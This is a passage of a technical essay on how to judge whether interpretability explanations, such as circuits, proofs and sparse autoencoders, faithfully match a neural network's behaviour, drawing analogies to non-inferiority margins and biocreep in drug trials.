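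Restricting the maps makes the test more sensitive. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and slightly more flexible ones reached it as training progressed. A researcher can therefore learn more from finding the simplest map that works than from the score of a very flexible map. But requiring linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't always. If a linear map fails, either the algorithm is wrong or the network stores the variable in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and note that earlier debate over the same question, about simpler *probes* trained on network activations, was never settled.

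### Several explanations with no gap at all

Even on a trained network, a test may be unable to distinguish between rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logic tasks, keeping them tiny so that they could check every possible circuit. One task was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute "A or B" and "not both A and B", then require both results to be true, or it could compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then require either.

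Their example network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits averaged 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. When they started from the algorithms instead, they tried only two, both of which fitted, and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy.

All of these explanations have a gap of zero, so neither a smaller margin nor more data of the same kind can distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the simplest would solve the problem, since that could mean rejecting a completely different explanation just because it has one more neuron. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

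These counts probably overstate the disagreement. The example network has only 18 connections, so many of its 85 circuits must be nearly the same. XOR also has just four possible inputs, aside from added noise, so a test has very few chances to tell two explanations apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic tasks at once, the number of valid explanations fell, though it levelled off after four tasks. A language model handles far more varied inputs, but it also has far more parts. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

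They also ask whether it matters that rival explanations fit equally well. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and they don't have to choose between them. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could treat rival explanations the same way, as long as the explanations agree wherever they will be used. Agreement on the tested inputs doesn't guarantee that. For example, one explanation might be that a model checks for a dangerous request, and another that it checks for certain words. Both could fit every test prompt and still give different predictions for a dangerous request in unusual wording.

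### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

In June 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argued in partial reply that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. The study used a copying task much like Huang's, with words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed condition. Three automatic searches per condition on each of five language models produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, even circuits from the same band overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.39, compared with 0.37 for circuits from different bands. Someone comparing the diagrams could easily conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

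The functional tests suggested the opposite. Connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In every model but the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of the circuits' performance. In those four models, copying the internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another also changed the answer as expected at least 94% of the time. The search seems to have selected among interchangeable routes, and small differences in the data affected which ones it kept.

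A test can find no difference because it is insensitive, so the researchers built a *positive control*, a case where they knew there was a difference. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by the first token. One rule required the network to copy an answer from the prompt, and the other required it to recall one from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of those, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads in the later layers and recall on the MLPs. The same search and comparison found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and the parts specific to one rule did not contribute to the other.

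The study also estimates that its main test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage as small as 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for a circuit on its own band. Few interpretability papers report such an estimate, though it makes a negative result much more informative.

Under resample ablation, band-specific connections did help their own band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. The researchers attribute this to the ablation method, because the advantage disappeared under zero ablation. This part of the argument is weaker, because zero ablation left accuracy near chance in the three largest models, where no advantage could have shown up, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The 160-million-parameter model gives better evidence, because the connections still raised its accuracy under zero ablation, by 12.7 points on both their own band and the others.

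Success on the positive control doesn't show that the method would detect a subtle difference, because copying with attention heads and recalling with MLPs are about as different as two mechanisms in a transformer can be. The study also didn't test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

The reply partly answers the objection from non-uniqueness by showing that two circuits with little overlap need not be rival explanations. It also supports a general account of the copying task, in which some heads track the previous word and others use that information to find and copy the next one. But it doesn't support any particular list of connections as *the* circuit, and it doesn't address Méloux and colleagues' harder case, where two different algorithms both fit the same network perfectly.

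### Controls that would help

A *negative control* is a case that should fail, and a *positive control* is one that should pass or show a known difference. A test needs both, because a test that rejects everything or accepts everything is useless.

| Control | What a sensitive test should find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ablated model | A large gap | Checks only that the test can detect a complete failure |
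| Deliberately wrong explanation | It fails the margin | Someone has to think of a plausible one |
| Untrained network, put through the whole procedure | Nothing passes | Doesn't show that the method can choose between explanations of a trained network |
| Network with a known mechanism | The right explanation passes and wrong ones fail | Such networks are usually small and simple |

Random circuits make weak controls because they are easy to beat. Each of the 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* outperformed all 100 random circuits of its size. A better control is an explanation that a competent researcher might have proposed, with about as many parts as the real one but one important claim changed. Sutter and colleagues came close to this on a simpler task, which was to decide whether two pairs of vectors are of the same type (equal or unequal). Along with two sensible algorithms,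 they tested one that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, so even the flexible maps didn't make every algorithm fit. After further experiments, however, they thought a larger map would have made this one fit too, so a control like this has to use the same map as the explanation being tested.

Untrained networks are most useful as a baseline for methods that train something, such as an alignment map or a probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same method on the same architecture with random weights and using the result as the baseline to beat. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. The paper describes the test as easy to pass and suggests harder versions, such as randomising a single block of the network or using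 a partly trained copy. A fully random network is less informative for an ordinary circuit test because it has almost no performance for a circuit to retain.

Comparing an explanation with a known mechanism is the most direct check, but the answer key can be wrong. Miller and colleagues re-examined a test on two compiled transformers like Shi and colleagues' synthetic ones. Three automatic search methods had not fully recovered the correct circuits. In one of the two transformers, the answer key included a connection that carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit under that method. The search methods used resample ablation, which leaves the information intact and so gives no grounds for keeping the connection. Once the answer key matched the type of ablation used, all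 three methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

Controls can also show when a margin is too wide. Suppose a circuit must retain 85% of the full model's performance to pass, and a deliberately wrong circuit of the same size retains 88%. The real circuit's 90% would then be poor evidence in its favour, however many prompts the researcher used. A stricter threshold could separate the two only if the wrong circuit reliably scored lower, and wrong explanations did not score lower on Sutter and colleagues' untrained networks.

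## Whether an average gap can vouch for individual inputs

Most of the scores described so far are averages over many prompts. A small average gap may be enough for studying how a model usually does a task, but it isn't enough for predicting what the model will do on a particular input. The average can be small even when some errors are large, if those errors cancel out or occur on very few prompts.

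Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the full model's logit difference is 2 on every prompt, while the circuit's is 5 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average gap | 0 |
| Retained share (baseline 0) | 100% |
| Average absolute gap | 3 |
| Same top answer | 50% of prompts |

The circuit picks the wrong answer half the time, but the first two rows show a perfect match. A formal test of the average gap wouldn't reveal these errors. With 10,000 prompts, the 90% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.05, so the circuit would pass TOST with a margin of 0.1.

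Shi and colleagues take the absolute gap on each prompt before averaging, which prevents errors from cancelling, but the average can still hide rare large errors. If a circuit matches the model exactly on 999 of 1,000 prompts and is off by 10 on the other, the average absolute gap is only 0.01.

To find a circuit's worst prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits on a million pairs of inputs each. One input in each pair was the prompt, and the other supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. For the indirect object identification circuit, the KL divergence from the full model averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64. The worst cases often involved giving someone a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The two inputs could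 differ in object and place as well as in names, which made the test harsh and probably explains some of the high average. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

### Whether circuits make the model's mistakes

A model's mistakes are an obvious place to look for hidden errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce those mistakes. They gave the model and the circuit the same list of candidate answers and recorded which one each ranked first. They then measured how often the two agreed, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. On a prompt the model got wrong, the circuit counted as agreeing only if it gave the same wrong answer.

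The tasks were indirect object identification, the docstring task, and six model-task combinations from the MIB benchmark, covering science questions and subtraction. The table shows some of the results, with mean ablation in the first four rows and resample ablation in the last.

| Task and circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues' circuit | 99.5% | 15.2% |
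| Indirect object identification, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Docstring, circuit found by hand | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Harder science questions, Gemma 2, 1% of connections | 80.3% | 54.4% |

GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of the indirect object prompts wrong, so the first row implies an overall agreement of about 98.8%. A circuit that reproduced none of the mistakes would still have scored 98.6%.

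Rarity alone doesn't explain why the circuits miss mistakes. Gemma gave wrong answers to 38% of the science questions used to find its circuit, and the difference in agreement was still large. The automatic searches didn't favour right answers either, since several of them were designed to match the model's whole output distribution.

Another possible explanation is that models tend to make mistakes on close decisions, where a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing each mistake with a right answer the model had chosen by a similar margin. On some of the science questions, the difference in agreement shrank or disappeared. On indirect object identification, it remained for every circuit. Under mean ablation, it fell from 57 to 40 points for EAP-IG but hardly changed for Wang and colleagues' circuit. That circuit agreed with the model on 94.9%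 of the matched right answers and 14.8% of the mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what this circuit was missing and added 63 outputs of attention heads at particular positions to the original 26. They tested both versions on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. Because there are only two candidate names, their percentages can be converted into counts.

| | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
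|---|---|---|
| Model's mistakes reproduced | 32 | 169 |
| Mistakes the model didn't make | 170 | 276 |
| Total mistakes | 202 | 445 |
| Gap in accuracy | 0.09 points | 0.85 points |

The original circuit's average accuracy is about ten times closer to the model's than the extended circuit's is. But the original circuit makes almost entirely different mistakes from the model, and happens to make a similar number. The extended circuit reproduces three-quarters of the model's mistakes. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41%, and simply biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20%.

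Many of the recovered mistakes depended on the object. For example, the model wrongly completed "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", the answer changed to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly recovered cases. This fits the earlier finding about kisses and necklaces. Wang and colleagues' circuit describes how GPT-2 small tracks the names, but it leaves out the object's influence, which sometimes decides the answer.

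Zhang and colleagues conclude that a circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour should reproduce the model's particular mistakes, though doing so wouldn't prove that the mechanism is right. This requirement seems reasonable for any claim about how the model behaves, but unnecessary for a claim about how the model usually succeeds.

A bad score on a single prompt isn't always a bad sign. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that large swings between prompts are mostly harmless when the score is a retained share calculated separately for each prompt. If a circuit falls short by 0.4, its share is 0.9 on a prompt where the model scores 4 above the baseline, but −3 where the model scores only 0.1 above it. This is a good reason to avoid retained shares on single prompts. These swings don't explain the missing mistakes, though, because Zhang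 and colleagues counted answers instead of calculating shares.

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt on subject–verb agreement. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections, so a circuit based on importance scores averaged over all the templates may describe neither group well.

### Wrong hypotheses that average out

Cancellation can also make a false hypothesis pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings were known. The method swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is true. In one test, the program added four digits without error, and hypotheses that got the order of the additions wrong correctly scored worse. The program's loss was already zero, so no swap could lower it and offset the damage from other swaps. When a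 program makes errors, some swaps can lower its loss, and a false hypothesis may pass as a result.

The simplest false positive involved two bits. The right answer was their XOR, but the program returned the first bit, which is right half the time. The hypothesis was that the program returned the second bit. Scrubbing kept the second bit and drew the first at random, which also gives the right answer half the time. The average loss didn't change, so the false hypothesis passed. This example is a little unfair, because the program did no better than chance and there was no performance to explain.

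The second example avoids that problem. The program was supposed to add up a list of numbers, the last of which was always 1 or −1, but it added 2 to every total. The hypothesis claimed that it ignored the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number with a random 1 or −1, with these results:

| Replacement | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 50% | 2 | 2 |
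| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| Average | | 2 | 2 |

Shuffling the answers gives an average error of 6, so this program does much better than chance. The hypothesis is false but recovers 100% of the loss, because the replacements that happen to correct the program's error offset those that double it.

The proposed remedy is to look at the loss on each example, which researchers at Redwood had already started doing. Here the loss changes by 2 on half of the examples, for an average absolute change of 1, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong. This check is more important for less accurate models, because when a model makes many errors, a wrong hypothesis has more chances to do better by accident.

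### Comparing losses or outputs

Even on a single input, two different outputs can have the same loss. If the right answer is 0, outputs of 0.5 and −0.5 are equally wrong. A reader commenting on the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* therefore proposed comparing the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original's.

The reader imagined a network that has learned to output $\sin(x)$, tested on unusual data where the right answer is always 0. Suppose scrubbing the network under a hypothesis changes its output to $\cos(x)$. Over a full cycle, both curves have a mean squared error of 0.5, so the hypothesis recovers all of the loss. But the mean squared difference between the curves is 1, so the scrubbed network is further from the original than either is from the right answer.

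One reply was that the researcher had chosen the wrong measure and, to explain why the network outputs a sine curve, should have measured its distance from a sine curve. The reader answered that nobody knows in advance which function to compare a real network with, whereas its outputs are always available.

Another reply was that matching outputs wouldn't guarantee a correct explanation either. A network might compute $\sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x)$ using three components. An explanation with only the first would match every output but miss the other two. GPT-2 small has something similar in its backup heads and the heads that oppose the right name. The reply is correct, but it only means that comparing outputs is not enough.

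The main defence of comparing average losses is that some of a network's behaviour is noise. Features that share neurons interfere with one another, which produces small errors with no pattern. A researcher who wants to know why a model does well on average, perhaps to predict whether it will do well elsewhere, does not need to explain each of these errors. Comparing outputs would penalise the explanation for leaving them out. In the extreme case, it would require explaining everything a randomly initialised network does.

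Critics answered in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* that a difference with no average effect on one dataset may matter on another. For example, a leftover memorised rule could be harmless on the test data but ruin the model's performance on other data. If an explanation implies that a change to the network should not affect the outputs, and it does, the explanation is wrong about something.

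The defence works for claims about average performance, but it relies on the researcher being able to recognise noise. GPT-2's mistakes on fewer than 1% of prompts could easily have been mistaken for noise, yet many depended on the object. Comparing outputs therefore seems the better default, and researchers should check whether a difference has a pattern before dismissing it as noise.

### Proofs that assume the worst

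The strictest response is to prove a limit on what the model can do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 transformers with one layer and one attention head, each trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

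Checking every input is also a proof, but it requires no understanding and quickly becomes impossible for larger models. Gross and colleagues used an explanation to shorten it. According to the explanation, the attention head attends far more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copies what it attends to, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. The first shortened proof works roughly as follows:

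1. Consider only simplified inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other number.
2. Prove that if the model is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it is also right on the input itself.
3. Instead of checking every order of the numbers, assume the order that is worst for the model.
4. Count every input that the proof can't confirm as a mistake.

Unlike an ordinary ablation, the proof assumes the unexplained parts take the values that would most reduce the model's performance, so errors in the explanation can't cancel and can only weaken the result.

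| Proof | Computation compared with checking everything | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 1 | 99.9% |
| Check simplified inputs | 1/4,000,000 | 95.3% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 1/67,000,000 | 70.2% |
| Same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 1/67,000,000 | 34.9% |

These results suggest a different way to measure faithfulness, using the tightness of the bound. Among proofs of similar length, a more accurate explanation tended to give a tighter bound, so the bound shows how much the explanation's errors matter, although someone still has to decide whether 95.3% is high enough.

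The theorem is also about average accuracy. A bound of 95.3% allows a model to get about 790,000 inputs wrong, though the models typically got about 13,000 wrong, and it doesn't limit how harmful any of those errors could be. Guaranteeing that something never happens would require a bound of exactly 100%, or a separate theorem about the dangerous inputs.

The main obstacle to larger proofs is that small unexplained errors compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof's bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

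Later work has extended the approach without removing this obstacle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyzed an MLP, which the earlier models lacked, and aimed for bounds that could be computed in no more time than it takes to read the MLP's weights. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) showed how, in principle, to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers many layers at once. On a small model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the whole model.

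A second line of work proves limits on the gap itself for every input in a small region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this for circuits in small image classifiers, where a region contains all slightly altered versions of some images. Circuits chosen by testing sample images stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits found with a verifier always stayed within it and were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, the average circuit grew from about 13 neurons to 16, but finding it took ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

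In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded the error of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. The bounds were loose in later layers, but the method's caution only partly explains this, because deliberate attacks also found large errors there. Retraining an autoencoder to make it easier to verify cut its bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain among the strongest. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to the model, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of single-synonym swaps. They verified each layer separately because current verifiers can't handle a whole language model.

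### A separate margin for harm

Drug regulators check for rare harms separately because an average benefit can hide them. A diabetes drug's main benefit is lower blood sugar, and a few extra heart attacks would hardly change the average reduction. From 2008 to 2020, the FDA therefore asked makers of new diabetes drugs to assess the risk of major cardiovascular events separately. Before approval, a company had to rule out an 80% increase in risk. If it could not yet rule out a 30% increase, it had to do so in a later trial.

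The increase in risk that such a trial can rule out depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients, so thousands of patients without events add very little. If the drug doesn't change the risk, a trial with two equal groups needs about 120 events for a 90% chance of ruling out an 80% increase, and about 610 for a 30% increase.

A separate margin for an explanation would similarly apply only to inputs where the model does something harmful. Zhang and colleagues made a comparable split, between right and wrong answers, in a harmless setting, and they needed 100,000 prompts to collect 884 mistakes. Dangerous behaviour may be much rarer. If it occurs on one input in a million, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no examples, and an explanation could then score perfectly while leaving out whatever causes the behaviour.

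To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, researchers need to test about 3 million random inputs and see no failures. At one failure per million requests, a model that handles a billion requests a day could still fail a thousand times a day. Researchers can find failures sooner by sampling inputs that are likely to cause them, but only if they have some idea which inputs those are.

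An auditor who only wants leads to investigate can tolerate a large gap between a circuit and the full model. Using the circuit to rule out dangerous behaviour is much harder to justify, because the behaviour could come from parts of the model outside the circuit, as many of GPT-2 small's mistakes did. Ruling it out requires a limit on what the omitted parts can do, and an average gap doesn't provide one.

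The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, hopes to estimate the rate of catastrophic behaviour from a network's structure because, as *Competing with sampling* explains, random sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. With about as much computation as running $N$ samples, the method in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. Those networks had random weights, so the result doesn't yet extend to trained models. The method also produces an estimate rather than a proof, though estimates may be the more realistic goal if worst-case errors keep compounding.

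## Who sets the margin, and what medicine's record shows

Someone has to choose the tolerance, whether it applies to an average, to the worst prompts or only to harmful behaviour. In a drug trial, the company seeking approval usually proposes the margin and a regulator reviews it. In interpretability, the researchers who found a circuit normally also choose the ablation, the score and the threshold, and nobody has to approve their choices. Medicine has decades of experience with people setting the margins for their own claims, and much of it is discouraging.

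### How often trials justify their margins

*Non-inferiority trials* (Rehal, Morris and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 168 trials that leading medical journals published between 2010 and 2015. Of these, 98% stated a margin, but only 46% gave any reason for it, even counting inadequate attempts. The most common reason was clinical judgment, often stated in vague terms. Only 8% of the trials cited earlier trials or statistical reviews.

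In the same review, 79% of the trials concluded that the new treatment was non-inferior. Researchers usually plan a trial so that an equally good treatment has an 80% or 90% chance of passing, so a rate this high would be expected if most new treatments are about as good as the old ones. It could also occur if many margins were too wide, and without a justification for the margins, readers can't tell which explanation is true.

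Taylor, Goldbacher and Graham (2024), in *Inferiority Complex*, found that more than half of 273 trials from 1966 to 2015 gave no rationale for their margin. A lack of guidance doesn't explain this, because they also found that 13 of 14 guidelines discussed how to choose one.

Commercial interest is only part of the explanation, because publicly funded trials have similar problems. Totton, Julious and colleagues (2024) examined 114 of them in *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*. Of these, 62 justified their margin, 24 did not, and the other 28 had too little documentation to tell. The 62 make up 72% of the trials with enough documentation, which is higher than Rehal and colleagues' 46%, although Totton and colleagues could also draw on protocols and other linked documents. Only 6 of the 62 used both clinical and statistical grounds, which the guidelines recommend. Most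 relied on clinical judgment alone, so a treatment could pass without any assurance that it beats a placebo.

Attard, Totton and colleagues (2022), in *How do we know a treatment is good enough?*, asked researchers how they had set the margins for 41 trials. In 18 of these (44%), the number of patients they could feasibly recruit had influenced the margin, and 23 respondents recommended considering this number. These researchers had consulted patients in only four trials. Nine respondents were "completely unconfident" that their own margin reflected what patients thought.

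The little evidence available suggests that interpretability justifies its margins no better than medicine does. Only two of the six circuit studies compared earlier gave a reason for their threshold, and neither reason explained the number. Feasibility also plays a similar role in both fields, but the limit in interpretability is how many parts a person can read, rather than how many patients a hospital can recruit. Marks and colleagues, for example, chose a circuit small enough to annotate by hand. That is a sensible way to choose what to annotate, but it doesn't show that the missing 79% of the performance is unimportant.

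### Whether "not much worse" is an acceptable aim

Some critics object to non-inferiority trials themselves, not only to badly chosen margins. The Italian pharmacologists Garattini and Bertele' (2007) made this case in *Non-inferiority trials are unethical because they disregard patients' interests*, and Bertele', Banzi and colleagues (2019) restated it in a letter. Doctors consider it unethical to give patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists. The critics argue that a non-inferiority trial also exposes patients to a treatment that may be worse than the existing one, and aims only to show that it isn't unacceptably worse. In return, patients are promised less important advantages, such as convenience, which companies often don't prove.

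Italy's National Bioethics Committee reached a similar conclusion and recommended that ethics committees approve only superiority trials. Garattini coordinated the group that prepared this opinion, so it isn't independent support.

Nunn, Meredith and colleagues (2008) replied in *The ethics of non-inferiority trials* with the example of tuberculosis. Existing drugs cure so many patients that a new treatment can hardly improve on the cure rate. But Nunn and colleagues pointed out that a shorter course would help more patients finish treatment, shorten their exposure to toxic drugs and cost poor countries less. Such a treatment would have little chance of succeeding if only superiority trials on cure rates were permitted.

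This is a good answer to the claim that all such trials are unethical, but it doesn't address the complaint about unproved advantages. Gladstone and Vach (2025), in *Do we need a health technology assessment approach for non-inferiority specifically?*, cite their earlier study of 87 non-inferiority trials, which supports that complaint. The trials claimed 170 advantages for the new treatments, and researchers could have assessed all but 19 of them, yet most trials didn't collect the data systematically. Gladstone and Vach suggest weighing the measured advantages against the measured loss instead of agreeing on a margin. People would still have to agree on how much loss a measured advantage is worth.

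Prescrire (2024), an independent French drug journal, took a position close to Garattini's when the European Medicines Agency was preparing its new guideline. It wanted new drugs, as a rule, to show superiority over standard care in at least two trials. It would accept non-inferiority trials only in rare cases, for drugs with robust evidence of lower toxicity or greater convenience. It also asked for a ban on using non-inferiority to a placebo as evidence that a drug is harmless, since every drug has some adverse effects.

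The European Medicines Agency's 2025 draft does not adopt these proposals. It keeps non-inferiority trials as an ordinary route to approval and still allows safety comparisons with a placebo. It is closer to Prescrire on unproved advantages, because a company may not justify a wider margin with an advantage it merely expects. The agency advises making the advantage a separate goal of the trial, for example by showing that the drug works and then that it is less toxic than the comparator.

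The ethical objection doesn't apply to interpretability, because no patient receives the worse treatment, but the complaint about unproved advantages does. People tolerate a gap because they expect to understand the explanation better than the full model. Papers usually support this expectation by reporting the number of parts in the circuit. The European draft distinguishes advantages that are clear before a trial, such as a pill replacing an injection, from those that need data, such as lower toxicity. A circuit's size is clear in advance, but it takes data to show whether studying the circuit helps people predict the model's behavior, and circuit papers seldom test this.

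Interpretability researchers also cannot require superiority on the original measure, because no explanation can match the full model better than the model matches itself. They could instead require an explanation to beat a simpler method at a practical task. The FLUX.1 graphs would have met that standard barely, if at all, since features chosen without a graph corrected colours almost as well.

### Two disputed margins

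The dispute over antibiotics shows how the choice of margin can affect which drugs companies develop. In 1992 the FDA advised antibiotic makers to use a margin of 10 percentage points for cure rates above 90%, 15 points for rates between 80% and 90%, and 20 points for rates between 70% and 80%. This allowed the largest losses where existing drugs worked least well. If the standard drug cured 75% of patients, a new one that cured only 56% could count as non-inferior in a large enough trial.

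The FDA abandoned this rule in 2001, and companies feared that the agency would require a 10-point margin everywhere. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so going from 15 points to 10 requires 2.25 times as many patients, and going from 20 to 10 requires four times as many. Critics of the change warned that companies would stop developing antibiotics. Their concern was reasonable. The other side's was too and, unlike the critics', it was about how much loss patients can accept. The FDA's 2016 guidance still describes margins of 10 to 15 points as common, so only the 20-point margin was dropped.

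A more recent case shows that a verdict can change even when the margin doesn't. NICE, which decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for, has a faster procedure for drugs that work about as well as one it already recommends and cost no more. *Clinical similarity in cost-comparison evaluations* (Edwards, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 appraisals under this procedure. All of them relied at least partly on indirect comparisons, which link two drugs through trials against a third treatment. Companies used a margin or a similar threshold in only about 10% of appraisals. They relied heavily on the absence of a statistically significant difference, which by itself proves little, and the independent groups that check their evidence for NICE often objected. The review found no clear position from NICE's committees on whether such results were enough.

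One of the drugs was crovalimab, for a rare disease in which the body destroys its own red blood cells. The company compared the share of patients who avoided blood transfusions and used a margin of 20 percentage points. Edwards and colleagues then repeated the analysis. In the table, positive numbers mean that crovalimab did worse, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Comparator | Company's analysis | Reanalysis |
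|---|---|---|
| Eculizumab | 1.7 points (−11 to 15): non-inferior | 1.8 points (−22 to 25): not shown |
| Ravulizumab | 7.7 points (−9 to 24): not shown | 7.9 points (−25 to 41): not shown |

The estimates hardly changed, but the intervals became much wider, and crovalimab no longer passed against eculizumab. Edwards and colleagues think this was mainly because the company had made stronger assumptions about how much results vary between trials. The company did not report those assumptions in its submission, so nobody else could judge them.

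Even the company's own analysis did not show that crovalimab was non-inferior to ravulizumab. The company didn't say this explicitly in its submission and instead reported a 93% probability of non-inferiority. NICE recommended crovalimab, which may well have been reasonable given the other evidence, including direct trials against eculizumab.

When there is no agreed margin, Edwards and colleagues suggest calculating the margin at which the drug would have a 95% probability of being non-inferior. Against ravulizumab, this is 31 points. They describe the figure as hypothetical and not clinically validated. It could help a committee see how large a loss the data don't rule out, but it could easily be misused as a margin, since every drug passes a threshold calculated from its own results.

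### Biocreep and chains of approximations

A series of reasonable margins can add up to a large loss. Suppose a new drug has to keep 90% of the standard treatment's effect. It passes and becomes the new standard, and the next drug has to keep 90% of *its* effect. After four such steps, the effect could be down to

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

or 66% of the original, although no single trial allowed a loss of more than 10%. Statisticians call this decline *biocreep*. If each drug had to keep only half of the previous one's effect, as the FDA usually requires for heart drugs, four steps could leave just 6%.

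Reusing a margin in fixed units can be even worse. In the earlier European example, the comparator beats a placebo by at least 10 points and the margin is 4. If companies use the same 4 points at every step, the guaranteed advantage over placebo falls from 10 to 6, then to 2, then to −2, so the third new drug could be worse than a placebo.

These are worst cases, and they are unlikely in well-run trials. A drug that is worse by the whole margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance that four in a row pass is about 1 in 2.6 million. Smaller losses are more of a concern. A trial with a 90% chance of passing an equally good drug has about a 37% chance of passing a drug that is worse by half the margin. Four such drugs in a row would all pass about 2% of the time, and the last would keep 81% of the original effect. Insensitive trials would make every step easier to pass.

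Interpretability has chains too. Researchers may replace parts of a model with sparse features, find a circuit inside the replacement, and then prune the circuit until it is readable. Write $m$ for the full model's score, $r$ for the replacement's, $c$ for the circuit's and $b$ for a common baseline. Then

$$\frac{c-b}{m-b} = \frac{c-b}{r-b} \times \frac{r-b}{m-b}$$

so a circuit that retains 90% of a replacement that itself retains 90% of the full model has a share of 81%.

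With agreement on the top answer, the disagreements can add up. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for their 18-layer model agreed with it on 50% of test prompts. A circuit that agreed with this replacement on 90% of the same prompts could agree with the full model on anywhere from 40% to 60% of them. Reporting only the 90% would be very misleading. (Their error correction and their tests on the full model reduce this problem.)

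A replacement can also lack parts that a circuit would need. A circuit can't include features that its autoencoder lacks, however well it matches the replacement. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) counted the features that had an appreciable effect on the output in autoencoders for one layer of the language model Gemma 2. The smallest autoencoder had 328 such features, and the largest, with about a million features in total, had 1,427. They estimated that the count would level off at around 1,990 as autoencoders grew, so the largest contained about 72% of the influential features and the smallest 16%. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130, so the largest autoencoder might contain only 28% of the influential features or practically all of them.

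Chains of comparisons are easier to avoid in interpretability than in medicine. Once a newer drug has become standard treatment, it may be hard to justify another trial against a placebo or an older drug. In interpretability, the full model is still available, and comparing the final circuit with it directly usually takes one more run. Researchers who report only how well a circuit matches a replacement model can't justify leaving out that comparison on similar grounds.

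### Margins chosen after the results

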